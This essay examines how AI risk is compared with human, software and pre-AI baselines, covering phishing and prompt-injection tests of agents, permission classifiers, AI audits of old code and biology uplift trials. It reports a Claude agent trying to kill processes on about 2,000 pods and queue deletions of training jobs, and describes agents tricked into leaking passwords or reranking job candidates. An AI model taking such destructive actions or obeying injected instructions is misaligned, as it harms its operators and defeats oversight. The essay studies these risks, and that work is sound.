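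In *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), the data security company Varonis describes a slightly broader test. The company gave an agent a realistic company inbox and tried four phishing scenarios, using two AI models and two sets of instructions. The agent sent passwords to an outsider in one scenario and customer records in another. Varonis gave it partial credit for the other two. Varonis concluded that agents are better than people at spotting technical tricks such as fake login pages, but worse at noticing that a colleague's request is odd.

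No employees took either company's test. A demonstration shows that an attack can work, which is enough reason to fix a product, but a claim that agents are worse than employees requires a failure rate for both. Demonstrations are popular partly because they take much less work than measuring those rates, which requires many trials and a group of employees who face the same attacks. Even if Varonis' four scenarios were a random sample of phishing attacks, two failures out of four would be compatible with a true failure rate from 7% to 93%.

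Good figures exist for employees. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, sent one simulated phishing email to each of 12,511 people at an American financial technology company. The click rate was 7.0% for easy emails, which had many warning signs and little connection to the recipient's work, and 15.0% for hard ones. Neither of the two kinds of training the company tried had a significant effect.

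The closest equivalent for agents is a benchmark of 220,000 evaluations in Litvak's *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026). Litvak gave 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing, to 11 AI models under 10 system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives its agent. With GPT-4o mini, the share of phishing emails that got through ranged from under 1% when the instructions put security first to 97% when they emphasized efficiency. Depending on the wording, the same model did far better or far worse than the employees Rozema and Davis studied. A claim that agents are worse than staff is therefore of little use unless it specifies the agents' instructions.

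Even these two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the emails were different and employees who never opened theirs count as not having clicked, while the models had to judge every message. A cautious agent can also block legitimate email. When Litvak penalized combinations of model and prompt that did this too often, only 4 of the 110 remained attractive.

### People working with a compromised agent

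Many employees now work with agents, so an attacker may have to deceive both. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing the best job candidate, with help from an agent the researchers had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a résumé changed how the agent ranked the candidates. Afterwards, the researchers asked the participants whether anything had seemed unusual.

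When the only warning was a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% of participants noticed a risk. Only 2.7% correctly identified the attack, although three quarters had said beforehand that they were confident of spotting problems with AI. People with technical expertise did no better than others (6.8% against 9.6% noticed a risk). A permanent reminder next to the agent's answers raised the share who noticed a risk to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the task raised it to 25%.

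This is strong evidence that a person is a weak check on a compromised agent. It doesn't show that the person would have done better alone, because no group worked without an agent. The researchers also used older models such as GPT-4o and chose attacks that worked in over 93% of trial runs. The newer models in Trajectory Labs' test resisted nearly every attack, so attackers would probably compromise current agents much less often.

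### Standards for human baselines

Researchers have begun to write down what a sound human baseline requires. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends that people get the same tasks, instructions, response format and tools as the AI system. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. It also asks for the test conditions and any differences between the human and AI tests, and it requires developers without a human baseline to explain why they don't have one.

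Few of the studies of agents meet even the basic requirement of testing people and AI on the same material.

| Study | People tested | AI tested | Same test for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment | 1,053 paid testers | Auto mode's classifier | Yes |
| Yan | 113 people outside software | A model that flags actions | Yes |
| Rozema and Davis | 12,511 employees | None | No |
| Litvak | None | 11 models | No |
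| Varonis | None | One agent set-up, two models | No |

Whom to test depends on the claim. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which suits a claim about "human-level" ability in general. For a claim about reviewing commands, the sample should be developers who are responsible for the code, just as doctors are the natural comparison for a diagnostic system. Anthropic's paid testers are closer to that group than the general public is, but they weren't protecting their own work.

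Each of Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command, so the 13.6% catch rate could mean that everyone catches about one in seven, or that one tester in seven catches nearly all of them and the rest catch none. In the second case, a company could have its most careful people approve the riskiest actions, and they would outperform the classifier. The decline over long sessions suggests that the real pattern is somewhere between the two. Planting several dangerous commands in each session would help show how much testers differ, although they might become suspicious after the first.

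### What equal error rates hide

Suppose a company finds that its agents and employees each fall for 10% of phishing emails. The risks could still be very different, because employees vary while copies of an agent are nearly identical. In the simplest case, each of 1,000 employees has an independent 10% chance of falling for any given email, while 10% of emails fool all 1,000 agents and the rest fool none.

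| When an attacker targets all 1,000 | Employees | Identical agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average number fooled per email | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that one email fools nobody | Almost 0 | 90% |
| Chance that one email fools everybody | Almost 0 | 10% |
| Chance of fooling at least one with 22 different emails | Almost 100% | 90% |

The identical agents and the employees have the same number of compromised accounts on average, but which group is safer depends on how many the company can survive. If a single stolen password is enough to ruin the company, the agents are safer against one phishing email, because nine times out of ten none of them falls for it. If the company can survive 100 compromised accounts but not 1,000, the agents are more dangerous.

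An attack that works on one copy of an agent is likely to work on the others, even though language models respond with some randomness and companies configure them differently. The attacks that Li and colleagues used worked in over 93% of runs on every model they tried, while the hard emails in Rozema and Davis's study fooled 15% of employees.

Varied staff also give the company early warning. In 36% to 55% of the combinations of email and training group that Rozema and Davis examined, someone reported the email before anyone clicked on it, which could give a security team time to delete it from other inboxes. If agents are identical, an email that fools one is likely to fool the others too, so they are unlikely to report it.

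Attackers can also keep trying. After 22 different emails, the agents' advantage has almost disappeared (last row of the table), and the email that finally works will work on all of them. An attacker can buy the same agent and practice on it privately, which is impossible with a particular employee. Litvak found that some of the best-performing instructions lost up to half of their ability to detect phishing once attackers adapted to them. But a company can correct every copy of an agent at once, whereas training hardly changed how the employees Rozema and Davis studied behaved.

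Retries matter for permission checks too. If each dangerous attempt had an independent 11% chance of getting past Claude Code's classifier, an agent that kept trying would succeed within three attempts 30% of the time. Claude Code therefore returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

An agent and an employee with the same error rate can also pose different risks if they have different access. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the potential damage from an agent's failure grows with its permissions. If a deceived employee exposes one mailbox and a deceived agent exposes a whole department's files, the agent is the greater risk even if it fails half as often.

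In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended AI training jobs on hundreds of chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. An employee could have typed the same commands, but an agent's mistakes are harder to stop because it can issue many more commands before a colleague notices the first.

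## Comparing AI with existing software and processes

When an AI system replaces another program or an office routine, its developers can argue that it need only be as safe as what it replaces, which is the railways' GAMAB rule. This argument is reasonable, though limited. Switching between equally safe systems adds no risk overall, and a stricter requirement could keep a slower or more expensive system in use for no gain in safety.

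Its main weakness is that often nobody has measured the old system's risk. A short list of known faults can mean that there are few faults, or that few people have looked for them:

known faults = actual faults × share that someone has found

In 2026, audits using AI greatly increased the number of known faults in widely used software that people had relied on for years.

### What AI audits found in old software

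PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On October 21, 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the flaws were more than a decade old.

A human developer was the first to notice one of them. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that the developer was fixing a finding from PHP's 2024 external security audit, its first in years, and saw signs of another problem in how PHP behaves when it runs out of memory. Nobody knew how to exploit it, every proposed fix had drawbacks, and the work stalled. On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a way to exploit it, and OpenAI independently reported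 the same root cause that day.

A company comparing a new AI system with its PHP software in 2025 would probably have counted this flaw as minor, if at all. By late 2026 it was critical, although the code hadn't changed. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that AI found the flaw before attackers did. That claim is hard to verify, because an attacker who had found the flaw earlier would have had every reason to keep quiet.

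The October list was incomplete too. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP's developers fixed seven more critical vulnerabilities in November, including one left over from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell. A clean audit is therefore limited evidence of safety, even if AI did the auditing.

The number of vulnerabilities found in a piece of software can depend heavily on the tool used to look for them, as the web browser Firefox shows. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a program that gave about 50 organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, so that they could secure their software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Most of that increase probably came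 from the stronger model rather than from Firefox becoming less secure.

Two audits can give a rough estimate of how many flaws both have missed. Suppose one finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The first audit found 12 of the second's 30, or 40%, so its 40 flaws are probably about 40% of a total of 100. Together the audits found 58, which leaves about 42 undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the audits are independent. Two similar AI models would tend to find the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low. If the overlap were 24 instead of 12, the estimated total would fall to 50.

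### How reliable the Glasswing totals are

Anthropic has also scanned open-source projects itself, using Mythos Preview and other Claude models. The counts it published for November 2 (Anthropic, 2026) fall at almost every stage.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 5,087 |
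| Patched | 629 |

The outside firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed, but that rate shouldn't be applied to the other 31,590, because Anthropic prioritizes the candidates that look most serious for review. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) adds that the confirmed findings include duplicates and real bugs that maintainers won't fix. The 3,225 findings that went to maintainers without outside review may include false alarms.

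Claude also overrates how serious the flaws are. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed 91% as real but only 62% as high or critical.

In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained about the lack of detail in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), objecting that almost none of the vulnerabilities had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. After five months of published results, the security company VulnCheck found many discrepancies in the data, although it considers AI very useful for finding bugs. These are good reasons to doubt the largest totals, but the 629 patches are harder to dismiss because maintainers had to write and release each one. Those patches are enough to show that many projects had more faults than their records suggested.

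### Old software when attackers have AI

The audits raised the estimated risk of old software, but AI can also raise the actual risk by helping people exploit its flaws. Anthropic warned in May that if a company released a model as capable as Mythos without strong safeguards, almost anyone in the world could soon exploit flawed software much more cheaply and easily.

Patches reduce this risk only where people install them. Cisco's security researchers estimated that roughly half of vulnerable PHP systems might never be patched, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). The PHP project no longer fixes versions older than 8.2, and at least 758,000 internet addresses were running unsupported versions.

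Attackers exploited the flaws, but on a smaller scale than many people feared. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes a campaign reported by the security company Dream. The attackers started with about 19,000 firewalls, narrowed these to 240 targets and compromised 24, including two that appeared to belong to an organization affiliated with the US government. Dream found signs that they had used Chinese AI models and had installed Claude Code. This doesn't establish how much the AI helped, and Dream considered the attackers well prepared and highly capable.

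The right baseline depends on who is deciding. Suppose a retailer's old software had a 5% yearly chance of a serious breach, which rises to 15% once attackers have capable AI models. Suppose also that a new AI system would have a 10% chance (all figures are invented). The retailer can't stop attackers from using AI models, so it should compare 10% with 15%, which makes the new system the safer choice. A company deciding whether to release the model that helps attackers should use 5% as its baseline, because its release would cause the rise. For the same reason, it can't fairly cite the 15% as evidence that the world needs its products.

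The retailer could also have AI audit the old software and then fix it. If that would cut the yearly risk to 4%, the repaired software is the baseline the new system has to beat. Sellers of replacements have little reason to mention this option. If the new system also runs on PHP, the same PHP flaws threaten both options and cancel out of the comparison.

### AI-written and human-written code

Researchers can compare code directly by having people and AI write the same programs and counting the flaws, but most studies have not done this. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce and colleagues, 2022) found that about 40% of 1,689 programs written with GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, were vulnerable, but it had no versions written without Copilot for comparison. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites two later studies with the same limitation. In one, 45% of AI-written samples failed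 security tests. In the other, 12.1% of 7,703 files attributed to AI on the code-sharing site GitHub had at least one detectable weakness. Without a comparable rate for human-written code, readers cannot tell whether the AI-written code was more or less secure.

A few studies do include people. *Lost at C* (Sandoval and colleagues, 2023) had 58 students write the same small program, some with an AI assistant and some without. Asare and colleagues (2023) took code in which a person had introduced a known flaw and asked Copilot to write the missing part. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) compared more than 500,000 Python and Java samples written by people and three AI models. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) looked at vulnerabilities in real projects.

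| Study | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Asare and colleagues | Human code known to be flawed | Copilot repeated the flaw about 33% of the time and wrote the fixed version about 25% |
| *Lost at C* | Students, same task | At most about 10% more critical bugs with the assistant |
| *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* | Existing human code, similar functions | AI code was simpler but had more high-severity vulnerabilities |
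| *AI Code in the Wild* | Typical code in real projects | People introduced over 75% of the vulnerabilities |

In the first result, Copilot repeated only a third of the human mistakes. This comparison favors Copilot because the test included only places where a person had already failed, which set the human error rate at 100%. A fair test would also include places where the person got it right and Copilot might not.

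The last result is a share of vulnerabilities, so we can't use it to compare the safety of AI and human code without knowing how much code each wrote. If AI introduced 20% of the vulnerabilities and wrote 10% of the code, its rate per line was 2.25 times the human rate. If it instead wrote 40% of the code, its rate was less than half the human rate. *AI Code in the Wild* also calculates a "net impact" score by subtracting the share of vulnerabilities that AI fixed from the share it introduced. A positive score should therefore mean that AI introduced a larger share than it fixed, but the paper interprets its positive scores as evidence that AI fixes more than it introduces.

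The 2025 comparison of 500,000 samples is the strongest evidence here that AI code was less secure, but the models it covers are now old. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) extends this kind of comparison to C, where memory errors are common, and notes that security benchmarks typically still lack a matched human baseline.

None of the four studies in the table measures how many flaws remain after the same reviewers have checked both human and AI code, which is what a software company most needs to know. Suppose people write 10 flaws per 10,000 lines and AI writes 12. If reviewers catch half of the flaws in human code but only 30% of those in AI code, 5 remain in the human code and 8.4 in the AI code, and the gap grows from 20% to 68%. These figures are invented, but *Securing AI-Generated Code* cites evidence that developers trust AI code too much and skip careful review.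 The gap could instead shrink if a company had AI audit all its code.

### MARIA and comparisons without correct answers

Software flaws have a definition, but for many office processes, such as scoring grant applications, nobody knows how many past decisions were right. Chen and colleagues at CSIRO, the Australian science agency, designed MARIA for these cases. It uses three kinds of relative test.

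- **Predictability.** Evaluators run each system several times on the same input, then on reworded versions of it, and measure how much the answers change.
- **Capability.** They compare benchmark scores, speed and agreement with human reviewers.
- **Interaction dominance.** The two systems play games against each other that a computer can score. In a persuasion duel, for example, each tries to change the other's stated belief.

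All three are only proxies for correctness. Capability can count for or against a system, because Chen and colleagues assume that a more capable system could do more harm if left uncontrolled. The games seem least relevant to the decision, since a system that wins arguments may still score applications badly.

In their case study, a language model replaced one of two human scorers. They had each application scored ten times and found that both the human and model scores were stable, though the model was slightly more sensitive to rewording. The model agreed with people less often than people agreed with each other. There were also signs that the new arrangement might favor large vendors, and it made prompt injection possible. They published no figures for these results and did not use the games.

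Lee and colleagues give a figure for a similar process, the review of bids for contracts. On 200 synthetic cases, the inconsistency rate was 0.2 percentage points lower for a person working with AI than for two people. Lee and colleagues interpret this as "no worse (slightly better)". The difference amounts to less than half a case and could easily be due to chance, so "no worse" would need a non-inferiority test to support it.

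### When both systems make the same mistake

Agreement with existing reviewers can be a misleading measure of a model's accuracy. In an invented example, reviewers accept or reject 100 applications and get 10 wrong, all from small firms whose plain writing they underrate. Model A learned from past decisions, so it makes the same 10 mistakes, plus 5 of its own. Model B judges the small firms correctly and makes only the other 5 mistakes. Model A agrees with the reviewers on 95 applications and Model B on 85, even though Model A makes 15 mistakes and Model B makes 5.

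| | Agreement with reviewers | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | – | 10 |
| Model A | 95% | 15 |
| Model B | 85% | 5 |

An evaluator who relied on agreement would choose model A, which makes three times as many errors as model B. Predictability wouldn't help, because both models could give the same answers every time. Chen and colleagues warn that agreement may be invalid if one system learned from the other's data. Their case study assumes that the AI's training has not reproduced existing risks. That assumption is hard to check for language models, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing and may pick up the reviewers' prejudices without being trained on their decisions.

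The solution is to find the right answer for the cases where the two systems disagree. Chen and colleagues recommend saving expensive expert checks for critical or high-risk disagreements. In a yes-or-no decision, cases where both systems agree add the same number of errors to each, so they cancel when we subtract one system's errors from the other's. Experts who checked model A's 5 disagreements would find the model wrong in all of them, so its marginal risk is exactly +5. For model B, they would check 15 disagreements and find the model right in 10 and wrong in 5, so its marginal risk is exactly −5.

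But the check would miss the 10 mistakes that model A shares with the reviewers. If the organization then adopted a slightly improved model A that made only those 10, the marginal risk would be zero, but small firms would keep losing. To find the shared mistakes, experts have to check some of the cases where everyone agrees. A random sample of 30 of the 95 agreed cases would include about three shared mistakes on average.

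Sometimes no expert can supply the answer, as with what a detained defendant would have done on bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) deals with this by calculating a range for the risk instead of a single figure:

risk = share wrongly released + ℓ × share wrongly detained

Here ℓ is how bad a wrongful detention is compared with a wrongful release. The court can observe the share of defendants who are released and commit a crime, but not the share who are detained unnecessarily. Suppose 8% of defendants are released and commit a crime, 30% are detained, and ℓ is 1. The risk is then at least 8%, if every detention was necessary, and at most 38%, if none was. Experiments that randomly show some judges an AI recommendation and withhold it from others can narrow the range. If the ranges for two systems still overlap, it may be impossible to tell which is safer, whereas a predictability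 score would always produce a winner or a tie.

### Medical devices and chains of comparison

American medical-device law shows what can happen when each product is compared with the one before. Since 1976, manufacturers have been able to sell most moderate-risk devices after showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, called the predicate. The manufacturer must show that the new device has the same intended use as the predicate and is as safe and effective. The technology must also be the same, or differ only in ways that raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

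The predicate may have entered the market in the same way, by comparison with an older device. Some of these chains of comparison end with products sold before 1976 that the FDA had never assessed for safety. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government, concluded that the process was not designed to determine whether a device is safe and effective.

The best-known example is a hip implant that the FDA cleared without a clinical trial. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the implant's claim of equivalence back through 95 devices and more than five decades. The manufacturer recalled the implant in 2010, after too many patients had needed a second operation.

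Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through a comparison with an earlier device, called a predicate. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) examined the predicates of AI devices that the FDA cleared from 2019 to 2021. More than a third of the devices had an immediate predicate that did not use AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed along the chain of predicates. Muehlematter and colleagues considered this a safety concern, but found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself. This is modest reassurance, because recalls reflect only the faults that somebody noticed.

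These chains can drift in two ways. One is a gradual loss of performance, like the rising error count of the retailer's successive refund agents. Suppose a program misses 5 tumors in 100, and regulators accept each successor that misses up to 2 more than its predicate. After five generations, a program that misses 15 could pass. Statisticians know this problem from drug trials and call it biocreep.

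The other is a gradual change of purpose. The first program might measure a tumor that a doctor has marked, the second might suggest where to put the mark, and the third might decide which scans a doctor looks at first. Each resembles the one before, but a mistake by the third could delay treatment for a patient whose scan no doctor has seen yet. The first program's safety record contains almost no evidence about that danger.

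Defenders of substantial equivalence can reply that it spares manufacturers from repeating a clinical trial for every small improvement, and that the FDA often demands more than a comparison. For many types of device, it sets "special controls", such as required performance tests, which apply whatever predicate the manufacturer chooses. A regulator can also compare each new version with the first one, not just the previous one. With the same margin of 2, a program that misses 7 tumors would then pass, but one that misses 9 would fail even if it was within the margin of its immediate predicate. This stops the gradual decline only if somebody measured the first program properly.

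## Measuring misuse risk against a world without AI

A refund agent or a driverless car does harm when it makes mistakes, but a misused model can do harm by working as intended, such as when it helps someone build a weapon or break into a network. That person already has other tools, so AI companies try to measure uplift, meaning how much more someone can do with the model than with the tools available to a comparison group.

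uplift = success rate with the model − success rate with the comparison tools

In an uplift trial, researchers give the same task to two groups of similar people, one with the model and the other with the comparison tools, usually search engines. Such trials are expensive and used to be rare. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic was the only one of seven AI companies to have reported one by July 2025, and that trial had only 8 to 10 people per group.

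### Books, search engines or last year's model

The result depends heavily on what the comparison group is allowed to use. Suppose 24% of people (an invented figure) can complete a task with a new model.

| Comparison group has | Success without the new model | Uplift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books only | 2% | 22 points | 12 |
| Internet search | 8% | 16 points | 3 |
| Last year's AI model | 20% | 4 points | 1.2 |

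The first row suggests a dramatic change in what people can do, while the last suggests that the new model hardly matters. Both can be true because last year's model had already caused most of that change.

Some evaluators measure a model's helpfulness against books and web search. In April 2026, Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts to rate how much its Claude Mythos Preview model would help someone plan a biological attack, on a scale from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and 4 meant rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The median score was 2. On this scale, a model could score 2 without being more helpful than the previous model.

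Anthropic also ran a trial with two comparison groups. Biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a plan for a difficult laboratory procedure, and graders counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each plan contained. Six people had only the internet, ten had the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical failures, significantly fewer than the internet-only group. The Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6.

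In a previous trial, however, people using the even older Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6 failures, which would reduce Mythos Preview's advantage to 1.3. The older model probably wasn't better than its successor, because its users had four days to finish instead of three, and with only ten people in each group, chance could also explain the difference.

Anthropic used a fixed limit instead of a comparison to decide whether the result was worrying. It would have considered the result notable if the assisted group had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures.

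### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

Earlier studies, including one by OpenAI in 2024, mostly tested planning and looking up information, but a good plan doesn't help someone who can't carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested work in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either AI (77 people) or only the internet (76 people). The participants worked alone on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

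The internet-only group could use search engines, textbooks and videos, but the researchers blocked chatbots and AI summaries in search results. Participants could read online forums but not post, and they couldn't email anyone for help. The AI group had the same resources plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

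The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they observed, their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% probability, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as they had.

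Other outcomes suggest the models helped a little. On the core task that people completed most often, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is more informative than the main result, but they had not planned the analysis in advance.

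The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the three companies that supplied the models, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design. The graders also did not know who had used AI.

### Applying a 2025 result to later models

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn the average novice into a competent laboratory worker. If the models had made success five or ten times as likely, the researchers would almost certainly have noticed. But the trial can't rule out a doubling, and it covered separate tasks rather than a whole project, which would also require obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

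The study is much weaker evidence about later models. A large uplift in 2025 would probably have carried over to stronger models, but a null result may only mean that the models weren't good enough yet. Users may also get better at working with AI. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and people in both groups considered YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from the best models.

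In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This doesn't contradict the 2025 laboratory trial, which involved a different model and different people. Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview is also newer than the laboratory trial, but it tested trained biologists writing plans, so it doesn't show how a novice would do in a laboratory with a 2026 model.

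The choice of task matters too. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices using models from about the same period with novices who had only the internet, but all the work was on a computer. Novices with AI got about 17% of the answers right, compared with 5% for those without it. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio. The ratio of the two accuracy rates is about 3.4.

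On one of Zhang and colleagues' eight sets of tasks, novices with AI scored 0.534 and those without it scored 0.582, so the uplift disappeared. The researchers had given the participants the key scientific paper for these tasks, and they suspect that this removed the need for AI to find it. A mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models make the result less certain. But if their explanation is correct, an uplift trial partly measures how hard the comparison group has to search.

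A trial that compares people with and without a model can also understate what the model could do on its own. On several of the benchmarks, AI models working alone did better than the novices who used them. An attacker who let the model do the work might therefore achieve more than the trial suggests.

### Marginal risk and open models

The use of marginal risk to judge AI misuse owes much to the debate over open models, whose weights anyone can download. Kapoor and colleagues examined these models in 2024 and proposed a six-step framework, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes.

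1. Specify the threat, including who might attack and how.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Examine the defenses that already exist.
4. Present evidence of how much risk the open model adds.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

An uplift trial mainly supplies evidence for the fourth step, and the other steps can change what that evidence means. Suppose, using invented figures, that a criminal can send 1,000 phishing emails a day without a model and 10,000 with one, and that email filters block 99% of them. A trial that counted only the emails written would show an increase of 9,000 a day. After filtering, 100 would reach people instead of 10, an increase of 90. That may still be serious, but it is a hundredth of the increase measured in the trial.

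The framework has been influential, but few evaluators apply it fully. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models.

Kapoor and colleagues followed an earlier policy brief that recommended measuring marginal risk relative to closed models or "pre-existing technologies". This wording left open whether the baseline should include AI. The choice mattered less when AI models added little to what people could find with a search engine, but it matters a great deal once existing models help substantially.

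### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen gave the two options names. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, or with only those available at a fixed past date such as 2023. A post-AI baseline also includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The two are connected by simple addition:

risk added since the pre-AI world = risk added by existing models + risk added by the new model

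In the invented table above, the new model's uplift is 16 points compared with internet search, but last year's model accounts for 12 of those points and the new model adds only 4. Two companies with identical models could therefore report uplifts of 4 and 16 points because they chose different baselines.

Alaga and Chen reviewed AI companies' safety policies and found that they inconsistently specified which baseline they used. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, is also vague about the baseline. It describes marginal risk as heightened when a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". If existing tools include last year's chatbots, a very dangerous new model could fail to meet that description.

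Trials and release decisions may also use different baselines. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that uplift studies of weapons and cyberattacks typically compare a model with internet search, even when researchers don't state this. That is a pre-AI baseline. If a company then argues that withholding its model would achieve nothing because others are available, it has switched to a post-AI baseline and needs a comparison with those other models, which its trial doesn't provide.

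The best argument for a post-AI baseline is that it describes the decision a company faces. If everyone can already use last year's model, withholding the new one prevents only the last 4 points of uplift. That is true only if the company can't do anything about the other 12. If last year's model is its own product, it could add safeguards or withdraw it. Koessler and colleagues noted in 2024 that it was unclear whether the baseline should include a company's own models or only its competitors' models. Including its own would let a company count the risk it created last year as part of the baseline.

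A pre-AI baseline is better for judging whether AI as a whole has made an attack too easy, because the measured risk doesn't fall each time another dangerous model comes out. However, it can exaggerate how much one company could reduce the risk by withholding its model. Alaga and Chen recommend that companies state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk before many small increases make it unacceptable. A company could report the risk relative to both a world without AI and a world with existing models, but its trials would need a third group with access to those models.

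### Baselines fixed to a date

One way to keep a baseline from moving is to date it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, does this in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would "otherwise" require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. In a footnote, Anthropic explains "otherwise" using the example of a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.

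Under this wording, a new model can't pass just because its predecessor was almost as helpful. If a 2025 model and a 2026 model could each replace the specialist, both have crossed the threshold.

The policy's threshold for weapons that already exist has no such date. It refers to models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, but doesn't specify what the help is compared with. A reader might assume the baseline is the internet, as in Anthropic's trials, but a company under commercial pressure could take it to be the company's last model.

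A baseline set at a fixed date is hard to reproduce in a trial. The best models of 2023 included OpenAI's GPT-4, so a faithful comparison group would need access to a model of that generation, not just a search engine. The internet also now contains text that people have written with AI's help since then, and researchers can't easily remove all of it, even if they block chatbots. A 2026 internet-only group therefore only approximates the world that the footnote describes.

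### The pace of research without AI

Anthropic uses a different kind of world without AI in its threshold for automated research. The concern here is that AI could speed up AI development so much that other dangers arrive before anyone is ready. One way to meet the threshold is for AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline pace, at least partly because of automation. The baseline has two parts, and progress has to be twice as fast as both:

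- the pace Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research
- the fastest pace it has observed without such contributions, over at least three generations of models

Doubling the pace means making two years of baseline progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of its models by 9, a doubled pace would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9). If the fastest year on record had instead multiplied it by 12, doubling that pace would require multiplying it by 144 in a year.

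On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows either. Relying on a forecast is sensible for an early warning, because research has already sped up by the time the effect is visible in better models, but outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen.

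Even the observed acceleration depends on an uncertain baseline. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to some of Anthropic's internal data and concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from figures in the company's private risk report. If the estimated baseline pace had been 2% lower, the result would have exceeded 2.

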